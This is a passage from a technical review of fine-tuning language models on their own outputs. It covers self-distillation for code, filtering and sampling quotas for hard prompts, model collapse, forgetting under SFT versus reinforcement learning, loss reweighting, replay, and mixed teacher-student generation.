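In October 2025, Thinking Machines used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses to the Tülu 3 prompts, sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell at every practical learning rate. Reducing the learning rate during the run could stop the decline, but the score didn't recover before the rate reached zero. The smaller Qwen3-8B also lost some of its IFEval score when trained only on its own chat responses.

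Thinking Machines suggests that the decline may come from finite batches, whose noise moves the student and makes the fixed data increasingly off-policy. This is plausible but incomplete. When the student drifts on a training prompt, the old model's responses should mostly pull it back. Nothing pulls it back on prompts outside the dataset, so the damage may occur there. Earlier training had also deliberately improved the model's instruction following, so a random change was more likely to lower the score than raise it. The learning rate matters too, because the company had chosen it for teaching the model new documents, which requires larger changes than preserving old behaviour. The experiment shows that self-generated data aren't always safe, but not how much a filter or a much lower learning rate would have helped. Filtering alone is unlikely to be enough, because Chen and colleagues found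 that training on correct self-generated answers still caused forgetting.

### Unverified code that improved the model

The zero-gradient result no longer holds if the developer changes the sampling temperature or drops the least likely tokens, as Schaffelder and Gatt did. A temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. With truncation as well, the training target for the next token $v$ becomes

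$$q(v) = \frac{p_0(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p_0(u)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \in S$$

and zero for all other tokens, where $S$ is the set that survives truncation.

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems from the model being trained. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, and ran no tests on the code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these samples raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points.

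They explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the name of a variable already in use. At a "fork", several choices could work, such as a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature protects the locks but discourages exploration at the forks, and a high temperature does the opposite. Training can improve both. Suppose the developer samples at a temperature of 1.6, as Zhang and colleagues did for this model, and keeps the smallest set of top tokens that holds 80% of the probability:

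| Position | Student's probabilities | After temperature | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.07, 0.07, 0.05 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fork | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.37, 0.29, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.44, 0.34, 0.22, 0 |

At the lock, all the probability moves to one token. The fork loses its least likely token and spreads the probability more evenly over the rest. This result depends on the sampling settings and the starting probabilities. If the lock's token probabilities started at 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the second token would survive truncation and its target probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.14, so training would make the model more likely to choose that wrong token.

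Two controls support the explanation. The untuned model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across different temperatures, so better sampling alone didn't produce the gain. Zhang and colleagues also sampled training data at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on these outputs still raised the score to 48.1%, so correct solutions can't be the main source of the gain. That score was the best from many combinations of checkpoint and temperature, tested on only 131 problems, though neighbouring combinations came within a point or two.

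Some of the models got worse at other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME maths competition, often because it had overfitted to patterns in its own output and replied with a block of code and no final number. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands. The two 30B models changed by about two points or less on nearly every test. None of these tests measured instruction following, so the results don't contradict those of Thinking Machines.

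Zhang and colleagues' results fit less easily with those of Lee and Liang (2026), who found in *Self-Verified Distillation* that training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions made it worse at code. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favors the likeliest tokens even where several continuations are reasonable. This may be part of the reason, but Zhang and colleagues also used 0.8 for Llama, with stronger truncation, and its code improved. The two groups also used different prompts and different versions of the 4B model. Until someone varies these factors one at a time, a developer should treat unverified self-training on code as an experiment, and separately test everything else the model has to do.

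Lee and Liang improved results by adding a filter that needed no answer key. The model judged each of its own solutions in three ways: whether the original question could be recovered from the solution, whether the facts and logic held up, and whether the answer was correct. It repeated each judgement five times, and a solution had to pass all fifteen. With eight solutions per question, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME and by about four points on each of two code tests. The headline gain of 16.7 points in maths is the sum of the gains on two benchmarks, so the average gain is 8.4. Asking the model only whether the solution was correct, five times, gave 4.9.

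Requiring a solution to pass all fifteen judgements makes the filter strict. If a correct solution passed each judgement with a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one with 0.70, and the judgements were independent, 46% of the correct solutions and 0.5% of the wrong ones would survive. The judgements aren't independent, since one model makes them all and may repeat the same error each time. Lee and Liang also found that strict checking could leave too little data when they drew few solutions per question.

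### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Filtering for correctness also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose a developer draws eight samples for each of 1,000 easy prompts, which the student passes 90% of the time, and 1,000 hard prompts, which it passes 5% of the time. The filtered dataset would contain about 7,200 easy answers and 400 hard ones. Each hard prompt has a $0.95^8$, or about 66%, chance of yielding no accepted answers, so about 660 of the hard prompts would be missing from the dataset.

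*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this bias against hard problems in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset with solutions from GPT-3.5. One part of the dataset had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest training problems in MATH. GPT-3.5 wasn't the model being trained, but a model that samples its own solutions also gets fewer correct ones to keep on harder problems.

A cap on easy prompts corrects the ratio without recovering the missing problems. For that, the developer has to spend more samples on the hard ones:

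| Rule | Samples drawn, easy | Answers kept, easy | Samples drawn, hard | Answers kept, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight samples each | 8 | 7.2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Eight samples, keep at most two | 8 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Sample until four pass | 4.4 | 4 | 80 | 4 |

Keeping the same number of passing samples for each prompt changes what the first update improves in expectation, from the average pass rate to the average logarithm of the pass rate. Because $\nabla \log Z = \nabla Z / Z$, where $Z$ is a prompt's pass rate, this multiplies the gradient by 20 for a prompt with a 5% pass rate and by about 1.1 for one with a 90% pass rate.

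Tong and colleagues tested quotas with a 7-billion-parameter maths model as the generator. Llama-3-8B scored 39.7% on MATH after training on about 590,000 solutions from sampling every problem equally. It scored 45.3% with a dataset of similar size that had up to 40 correct solutions to every problem, and 46.6% with one that favoured hard problems. Scores on easy grade-school problems hardly changed, and a base model specialised in maths gained only about a point on average. Adding a single solution for each missing hard problem did little for MATH scores. Filling the quotas took about 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU.

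Some developers first estimate how difficult each problem is for the model. *HS-STaR*, a 2025 method for preference training, draws a preliminary set of samples and then spends the rest of its budget on problems near the limit of the model's ability. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, kept only questions with at least one success and one failure in four attempts. With only four attempts, such a rule would keep 88% of prompts with a pass rate of 0.5, 34% of those at 0.9, and 19% of those at 0.05, so it would discard most of the hard prompts that the model could solve with more attempts.

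Drawing more samples also produces more lucky guesses. Suppose the student can work out a four-option question in 5% of attempts and otherwise guesses at random. It picks the right option 29% of the time, and 83% of its accepted answers are guesses. Drawing more samples doesn't change that proportion. For hard prompts, using open-ended questions or also checking the reasoning is better.

The imbalance can grow over repeated rounds of training. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) report in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* that solutions to difficult problems had almost disappeared after several rounds. They gave the model guiding hints on those problems, which took less compute than drawing enough samples to restore the balance. But the model might hardly ever write such a solution without the hint, so training on it can bring back some of the mismatch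 that self-generated data avoids.

### Repeated rounds and model collapse

Rare outputs can disappear when each new model learns from its predecessor's output, a process that Shumailov and colleagues (2024) named "model collapse". If a model produces an output once in 1,000 responses on average, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, which would leave a successor trained only on that sample with no examples of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse depends on discarding the original data, and that keeping it alongside the synthetic data prevents collapse.

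Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, analyse a simple case that shows what keeping the data achieves. A learner estimates an average from real data, generates new data around its estimate, and estimates again. Let the first estimate have variance $\sigma^2$, and let each new batch add the same amount of noise. If the learner uses only the latest batch, the errors add up and the variance after $t$ rounds is $t\sigma^2$. If it keeps everything and weights all rounds equally, the variance is

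$$\sigma^2 \sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{1}{k^2} \;\to\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\sigma^2 \approx 1.64\,\sigma^2$$

After ten rounds, the variance is $10\sigma^2$ in the first case and $1.55\sigma^2$ in the second, so keeping the original data limits the damage. But the learner would have done better to stop after the first round, when the variance was $\sigma^2$, and ten rounds of real data would have reduced it to $0.1\sigma^2$. Amin and colleagues also show that a standard classifier can stop improving when earlier classifiers supply more than half of the new labels, even if it keeps all the earlier data.

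Little of this applies to one round of filtered SFT, which adds sampling error only once. The correctness check also adds information that the student didn't have, which neither of these models includes. But the check tests only correctness, so a valid method can still disappear if the student rarely uses it. The risk is greater for a developer who uses each release to write the next one's training data. Restarting from the original weights each round, as Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues did, limits how far the weights drift. When Singh and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, the resulting model did about as well on the coding task it was trained on but worse on a different coding test.

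### New abilities or more reliable ones

A filter can only select from what the student writes, which suggests that self-training makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate $p$, pass@k equals $1 - (1-p)^k$. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Raising its pass rate to 50% makes it ten times as likely to succeed on the first attempt but only raises pass@64 from 96% to almost 100%.

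Average accuracy can rise even when a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0%. Average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 26% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 50%. Training that neglects hard prompts could produce this result.

In self-training experiments, Singh and colleagues found that PaLM 2-L improved on pass@$k$, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, at every value of $k$ they tried. The gain was usually largest at $k = 1$, which suggests that the model mainly became more reliable. In the Apple experiments, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, a larger gain than in its first-attempt accuracy. This is good evidence that the model's answers stayed varied, but five attempts are too few to show whether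 it gained a new ability or became more consistent at something it could already do occasionally.

STaR's arithmetic results show that repeated self-training can extend what a model can do, as well as make it more reliable, when hard problems are built from the same steps as easy ones. At the start, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and had almost no success with longer ones. After 16 rounds, it answered 89.5% of sums of up to five digits correctly, and hints that gave the correct answers made it improve faster. The steps it learned from its correct solutions in each round also worked on longer sums, so it came to solve problems that it could almost never solve before.

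A stronger model is sometimes the more direct source of training data. Singh and colleagues' smaller model, PaLM 2-S, learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

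## Limiting forgetting by resampling the data or changing the loss

Training on one task can make a model worse at others. Developers can limit this forgetting by sampling new responses from the student as it trains, taking smaller training steps, changing the loss, or mixing in examples of its old behaviour. Much of the interest in sampling new responses comes from *Retaining by Doing*, in which Chen and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning.

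### Gain on one task, drop on the others

Chen and colleagues started from four chat models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each on one task at a time. The tasks were IFEval (instruction following), MMLU (general knowledge) and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. If $A(\theta, \mathcal{T})$ is a model's accuracy on task $\mathcal{T}$, then

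$$\text{gain} = A(\theta_{\text{after}}, \mathcal{T}) - A(\theta_{\text{before}}, \mathcal{T}) \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left[A(\theta_{\text{before}}, \mathcal{T}'_j) - A(\theta_{\text{after}}, \mathcal{T}'_j)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{T}'_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}'_M$ are the other tasks. These included competition maths and two safety tests. A negative drop means that the model improved on them.

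The SFT data were the correct responses from the 70B Llama teacher. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt (five here), raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

| Student and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
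| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The gap was much smaller for Qwen on IFEval. SFT gained 7 points more than GRPO there and lost 5.6 points elsewhere, a tradeoff some developers would accept. Using a teacher from the student's own family did not obviously reduce forgetting, since the Llama student forgot more than the Qwen student on every task.

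SFT also made Llama worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after SFT on MMLU and to zero after SFT on Countdown. The zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers to ordinary requests. After GRPO on any of the three tasks, the win rate stayed above 41%.

But these figures come from one training recipe. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) later eliminated the drop for Llama on MMLU by changing only the learning rate and batch size.

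### Why copying a teacher might have been safer

The two directions of KL divergence suggest the opposite result. SFT minimises the forward KL, which heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the target distribution contains, so the student should spread its probability across the whole target. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the reverse KL, which penalises the student for writing things the target rarely contains. The student can keep this penalty low by moving to one cluster of good responses, or mode, and abandoning the others.

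Chen and colleagues examined this with a simulation that represents kinds of behaviour as bell curves on a line. The target has an old mode centred at −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new mode centred at 3.5, with 25%. They trained a student until its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, then measured how much overlap with the old mode it had lost.

The first student was a single bell curve near the old mode. Forward KL stretched the curve towards the new mode and left some probability near the old one, for a loss of 0.64. As expected, the loss was larger with reverse KL, but only slightly, at 0.70.

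The order reversed when the student had two curves, one already on the old mode and a spare one at 0.5. Forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL lost almost nothing. With forward KL, all the training samples come from the new mode. The student can make them more likely by moving the spare curve or by giving it a larger share of the total probability, which reduces the old curve's share. With reverse KL, most samples come from the student's old curve, where it already matches the target, so training mainly moves the spare curve to the new mode. A language model resembles the two-curve student because it already responds to different requests in different ways.

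The simulation also shows that forward KL, which trains a model to cover the whole target distribution, preserves old behaviour only if the training data include that behaviour. A teacher's responses to one task don't include it, so the usual intuition that forward KL preserves old behaviour is wrong in this case.

The simulation is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning itself. The forward run used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse run, and at the lower rate it did not reach the new mode in the time allowed. When the spare curve started further from the new mode, reverse KL also began to lose old behaviour. Fresh samples may therefore protect a student less when the new skill is far from anything it can already do.

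### Fresh samples explain most of the protection

GRPO differs from SFT in more than its data. It usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model, and it weights each answer by its advantage, which is how far its score exceeds the group's average. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty and found a similar balance of gain and drop, except for the Llama models on IFEval. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm with no advantage estimate. With REINFORCE, Llama 8B gained 8.6 points on MMLU with no drop. On Countdown it gained only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 under GRPO, so it may have avoided forgetting there only because it learned little.

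In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested another explanation, that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it also learns from wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions. Sampling from the current student and training only on its correct answers, which amounts to rejection sampling at every step, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that here used fixed correct and incorrect responses from other models, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Training on wrong answers was therefore not needed to preserve old abilities, and it didn't preserve them when the data were fixed.

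### How often to resample

Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested schedules that need less. They drew five responses to each prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. This data reduced forgetting on IFEval but could be worse than the teacher's data on MMLU. Llama 1B dropped 34.6 points after training on its own MMLU answers and 28.9 after training on the teacher's.

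Resampling the responses at the start of each epoch worked much better. Both Qwen models were trained this way on IFEval and MMLU until they at least roughly matched the accuracy that teacher SFT had reached, and forgetting was mild or absent. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run came close to GRPO, with slightly less gain and slightly more forgetting. A team that has already done a reinforcement learning run can therefore reuse its samples for SFT.

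An experiment on shortening reasoning suggests that resampling the data in rounds isn't always enough. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per maths problem from the current student, kept the correct ones of up to 3,500 tokens, and applied SFT at every step. Their 1.5B student's average response shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%.

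For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B student on a fixed dataset with as many questions as 50 of these steps would use, then repeated this for seven rounds, redrawing the dataset each time. Responses became only modestly shorter, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell substantially. They call this variant off-policy, but by the usual standard it was approximately on-policy because each round began with new samples.

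The conflict with per-epoch resampling may come from a difference in goals. Selecting short solutions deliberately changes how the student reasons, while selecting correct ones mostly reinforces what it already does. The experiment also measured accuracy only on maths, the subject of the training, so it provides little evidence about unrelated abilities. A developer who resamples in rounds should measure accuracy after each round and shorten the rounds if it falls.

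Sampling temperature also matters. Zhao and colleagues' student trained well only at 1.0. At 0.3 and 0.6, it shortened its answers too far and lost accuracy, and at 1.2 and 1.5, training became unstable.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a general rule for when models forget. They trained dozens of versions of a 3B Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, and reinforcement learning retained more than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task. The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence from the original model to the tuned one, measured only on prompts from the new task:

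$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\right]$$

Such a rule would be convenient, because a developer could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

The strongest evidence comes from a small image network that was trained to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then trained further on the digits alone, where any digit with the correct parity counted as right. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

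They also built training labels that were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the network's original predictions. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after reinforcement learning. The labels follow the same distribution that rejection sampling produces, so in the image experiment, filtered data from the starting model caused less forgetting than resampling did. In Chen and colleagues' language models, however, filtered data from the starting model caused severe forgetting.

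The number of possible answers may explain part of this difference. An image has only ten possible labels, while a prompt has an enormous number of possible responses and the dataset holds at most five of them, so chance imbalances in a fixed sample matter much more for responses.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model. The proof assumes a simpler family of distributions than neural networks produce, so it supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee that the result holds for neural networks.

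Chen and colleagues measured the same KL divergence in their two smaller models and found a weaker relationship:

| Student and trained task | KL, own data | Drop, own data | KL, teacher's data | Drop, teacher's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 |
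| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 |

The reported overall correlation of 0.52 isn't a fair test of the rule, because it pools tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The comparisons within each row are stronger evidence against the rule. In four of the six, the dataset with the lower KL caused more forgetting, though some of those gaps are small and each KL estimate used only 100 examples.

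GRPO had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop in all six cases. KL therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from SFT quite well, but it is unreliable for choosing between two SFT datasets. A developer can monitor KL for early signs of forgetting but still has to test the old abilities directly.

### Learning rate and batch size

The most serious challenge to the case for on-policy data came in November 2026. Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with the released data and evaluation code, averaging three runs of each. They then lowered the learning rate and batch size for SFT and changed nothing else. Each cell gives the gain, then the drop:

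| Student and trained task | SFT, high learning rate | SFT, lower rate and batch size | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3, 33.0 | 12.1, −0.6 | 12.0, 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6, 25.9 | 18.2, 1.6 | 21.4, 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3, 24.0 | 6.2, 2.7 | 8.7, 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3, 20.8 | 24.6, 3.9 | 21.6, 0.3 |

On MMLU, the 8B model went from a 33-point drop to a 0.55-point improvement, and the gain also rose. The teacher's responses stayed the same, so most of the forgetting in these cases came from the training settings. GRPO still retained more in the 1B model, so the settings don't explain all of the forgetting.

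Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate on self-generated data, but the student didn't reach the same accuracy even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues lowered both the learning rate and the batch size. In the MMLU case, they cut the learning rate to a fifth and the batch size from 128 to 16, so the student took eight times as many steps, which was enough to learn the task.

It is also unclear which settings produced the original figures. The paper gives a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 8B model, while Joshi and colleagues took $5 \times 10^{-5}$ from the released training script.

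The results of *RL's Razor* are harder to explain this way. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, and their range included the combination that later worked best for Joshi and colleagues on the same chemistry task. Reinforcement learning still did better. Shenfeld and colleagues used a 3B model and Joshi and colleagues used a 7B one, so the protection from fresh samples may matter more in small models.

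Joshi and colleagues offer a cheap way to find good settings:

1. Start with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
2. Train, then measure the gain and the drop.
3. If the drop exceeds 2 points, try a lower rate. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. When the search ends, pick the run with the highest gain minus drop, and test whether a larger batch improves it.

This took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best result on the third. Using only three tests (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests) led to the same choices as testing all nine abilities. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights moved was a useful sign of forgetting.

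A small average drop can hide a large loss on one test. The best chemistry run dropped only 1.4 points on average, but its IFEval score fell from 73.3 to 64.2 while its coding score improved. A team that cares about instruction following should set a separate limit on how far it can drop. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that required written answers and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests, so testing only multiple-choice knowledge would miss most of the damage.

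### Changing the loss when the data are fixed

A team may have a set of teacher responses and no means of resampling, perhaps because no program can check the student's answers. It can still change how strongly each token affects the student. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe many such methods with one formula. At each position, the loss pulls the student towards a target

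$$Q_t = \gamma_t\, \delta_{y_t} + (1 - \gamma_t)\, \tilde{\pi}_t$$

where $\delta_{y_t}$ puts all the probability on the example's token, $\tilde{\pi}_t$ spreads it over alternatives, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much the loss trusts the example. Ordinary SFT has $\gamma_t = 1$.

In the earlier three-token example, the student gave "The" a probability of 0.70, "It" 0.25 and "Certainly" 0.05. If the teacher's response opens with "Certainly", the methods set these targets:

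| Loss | "The" | "It" | "Certainly" | First push on "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Weighted by the student's probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Weighted by the student's uncertainty | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| SFT with an equal KL penalty | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the probability the student gives that token. Unlikely tokens then have little effect, whether they reflect a stylistic habit or a fact the student needs to learn. Focal loss does roughly the reverse, reducing the loss on tokens the student already predicts well. Though meant to limit forgetting, DFT can make pattern overfitting worse, because it keeps reinforcing a stock phrase at nearly full strength once the student has picked it up.

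Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT) weights each token's loss by the entropy of the student's prediction. A token counts less where the student puts most of its probability on one option, even if that option differs from the training target, and more where several options are plausible. *InfoSFT* (2026) also proposes token weights intended to reduce forgetting.

A KL penalty has no effect at the first step, when the student and the original model are identical, and grows as they separate. If the penalty and the training loss have equal weight, the student's probability for "Certainly" settles at 0.53 instead of approaching 1. Anchored SFT combines this penalty with DFT's weighting. Proximal SFT stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds the probability from an older copy of the student by a set ratio. With a 20% limit, "Certainly" could rise only from 0.05 to 0.06 before the copy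 was updated. Any of these limits can be too tight for the student to learn the task, as Shi and colleagues' KL penalty was.

Xie and colleagues' own method, TARGET-SFT, keeps DFT's trust in likely tokens but fills the remainder with a blend of the student's and a teacher's predictions. An unlikely token can therefore still gain probability if the teacher supports it. This requires a teacher's token probabilities as well as its text. Average accuracy on tests in the trained subject was:

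| Student and data | Before training | SFT | Weighted by probability | TARGET-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, maths | 14.3 | 13.0 | 24.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, long maths solutions | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 52.7 |

Probability weighting helped in the first and last rows, where ordinary SFT made the student worse. In the other two, it lowered scores by over 8 points, probably because the student needed to learn tokens to which it assigned low probability. The 49.5 is not directly comparable with the scores beside it because that model used a lower sampling temperature.

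None of these scores measures forgetting on other tasks. Every run also used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate at which Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting in Llama 8B, so some of the benefit might disappear at a lower rate. It is therefore better to try reducing the learning rate first, since this needs no new loss and doesn't discard unfamiliar content.

### Replaying old behaviour

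Replay mixes examples of old behaviour into the new training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The replay term can be the usual next-token loss on old text or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on that text. Developers rarely have a model's original training data, so the team had the model write the replay text itself, without a prompt.

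They tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing hardware. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to the model's own text or to public pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. Replaying the OLMo data with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. That loss trains the student to imitate unfamiliar text, which adds a data mismatch, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions. On self-generated text, the two losses have the same average gradient, but the KL gradient is less noisy.

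Replay can also shorten training. In small models trained from scratch, Marek and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but needed proportionally more steps. With replay, they could use a high learning rate and finish sooner with little forgetting. LoRA did not work as a substitute for replay, because in a 205-million-parameter model it learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

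Replay cannot help much if the model has no spare capacity. After pretraining on 20 tokens per weight, a model with 6 million weights learned Spanish without losing English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

This evidence is limited for chat models because Marek and colleagues measured forgetting in the Verilog experiment with three multiple-choice benchmarks, the kind of test that Joshi and colleagues found least affected. Text that a model writes without a prompt also contains few conversations, so training on it may not preserve instruction following or refusals.

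Replaying answers to prompts is more direct. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing new task data with some of the original model's post-training data and responses from the unmodified model, Nemotron 3 Super. Jupiter-N's developers could generate responses for the abilities they wanted to keep, such as chat and reasoning. Thinking Machines found that plain SFT on such responses can weaken instruction following, so adding a KL penalty on the same prompts is a reasonable precaution.

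The replayed answers can also come from the student's latest checkpoint. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), this checkpoint answers a small number of old prompts, and the answers that score well are added to the next round of SFT data. Replaying low-scoring answers did worse than replaying stored examples, so the filter is essential. If the checkpoint has already lost a skill, few of its answers to prompts that require that skill will pass the filter, and a developer will need saved answers from the original model for those prompts.

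## Combining a stronger model's knowledge with the student's own outputs

Training on the student's own responses limits forgetting, but those responses can't contain a method the student never finds. A stronger model can supply the method, but training on its text also teaches the student its writing habits. Researchers have tried to separate the method from these habits, either by having both models write parts of the same response or by having the student write the whole response and using the stronger model only to score it.

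### Two models writing one response

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), Yang, Pang and colleagues had the student rewrite reference answers in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. This keeps most of the answers' content and removes much of the mismatch between the training data and the student's own outputs. The method has done less well with reasoning models.

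Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, compared a version of this method with their own, TESSY, which they released in April. Their student was Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and their teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that is better at programming. They divide the text of a solution into capability tokens, which do the problem solving (code, numbers, deductions), and style tokens, which connect it ("Okay, let's see", "for example"). The teacher should write the capability tokens and the student the style tokens:

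1. The student starts the response and writes up to 20 tokens.
2. A small classifier, called a boundary predictor, labels each token as style or capability. The program discards everything from the first capability token onwards.
3. The teacher continues from that point for up to 20 tokens. A second boundary predictor finds the first style token, and the program discards everything from there.
4. The models alternate until the thinking ends. If a predictor finds nothing to discard, the same model carries on.
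5. The student writes the whole final answer.

Both predictors are copies of a 0.6B model. Huang and colleagues trained them on 100,000 segments of each model's thinking, in which the teacher had marked the style phrases. The method still worked with only 500 segments, but its score on OJBench, a set of competition programming problems, was 2.5 points lower. The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens.

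| Training data for Qwen3-8B | OJBench | LiveCodeBench-Pro | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 | 25.35 | 60.16 |
| Teacher's responses | 8.73 | 22.10 | 55.81 |
| Best of five student responses, chosen by the teacher | 18.32 | 26.06 | 60.61 |
| Student's responses, written with the teacher's answer in view | 14.22 | 19.26 | 60.61 |
| TESSY | 25.43 | 36.69 | 59.34 |

Training on the teacher's responses cut the student's OJBench score by more than half. Rejection sampling did no harm but barely improved the student, and rewriting made the student worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that the student learns shortcuts from rewriting, because a model that can already see the answer doesn't need to work towards it.

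The result depends on who writes the final answer as well as who writes the thinking. These are the OJBench scores for the four combinations:

| | Teacher writes the final answer | Student writes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes all the thinking | 8.73 | 12.50 |
| The models alternate | 11.85 | 25.43 |

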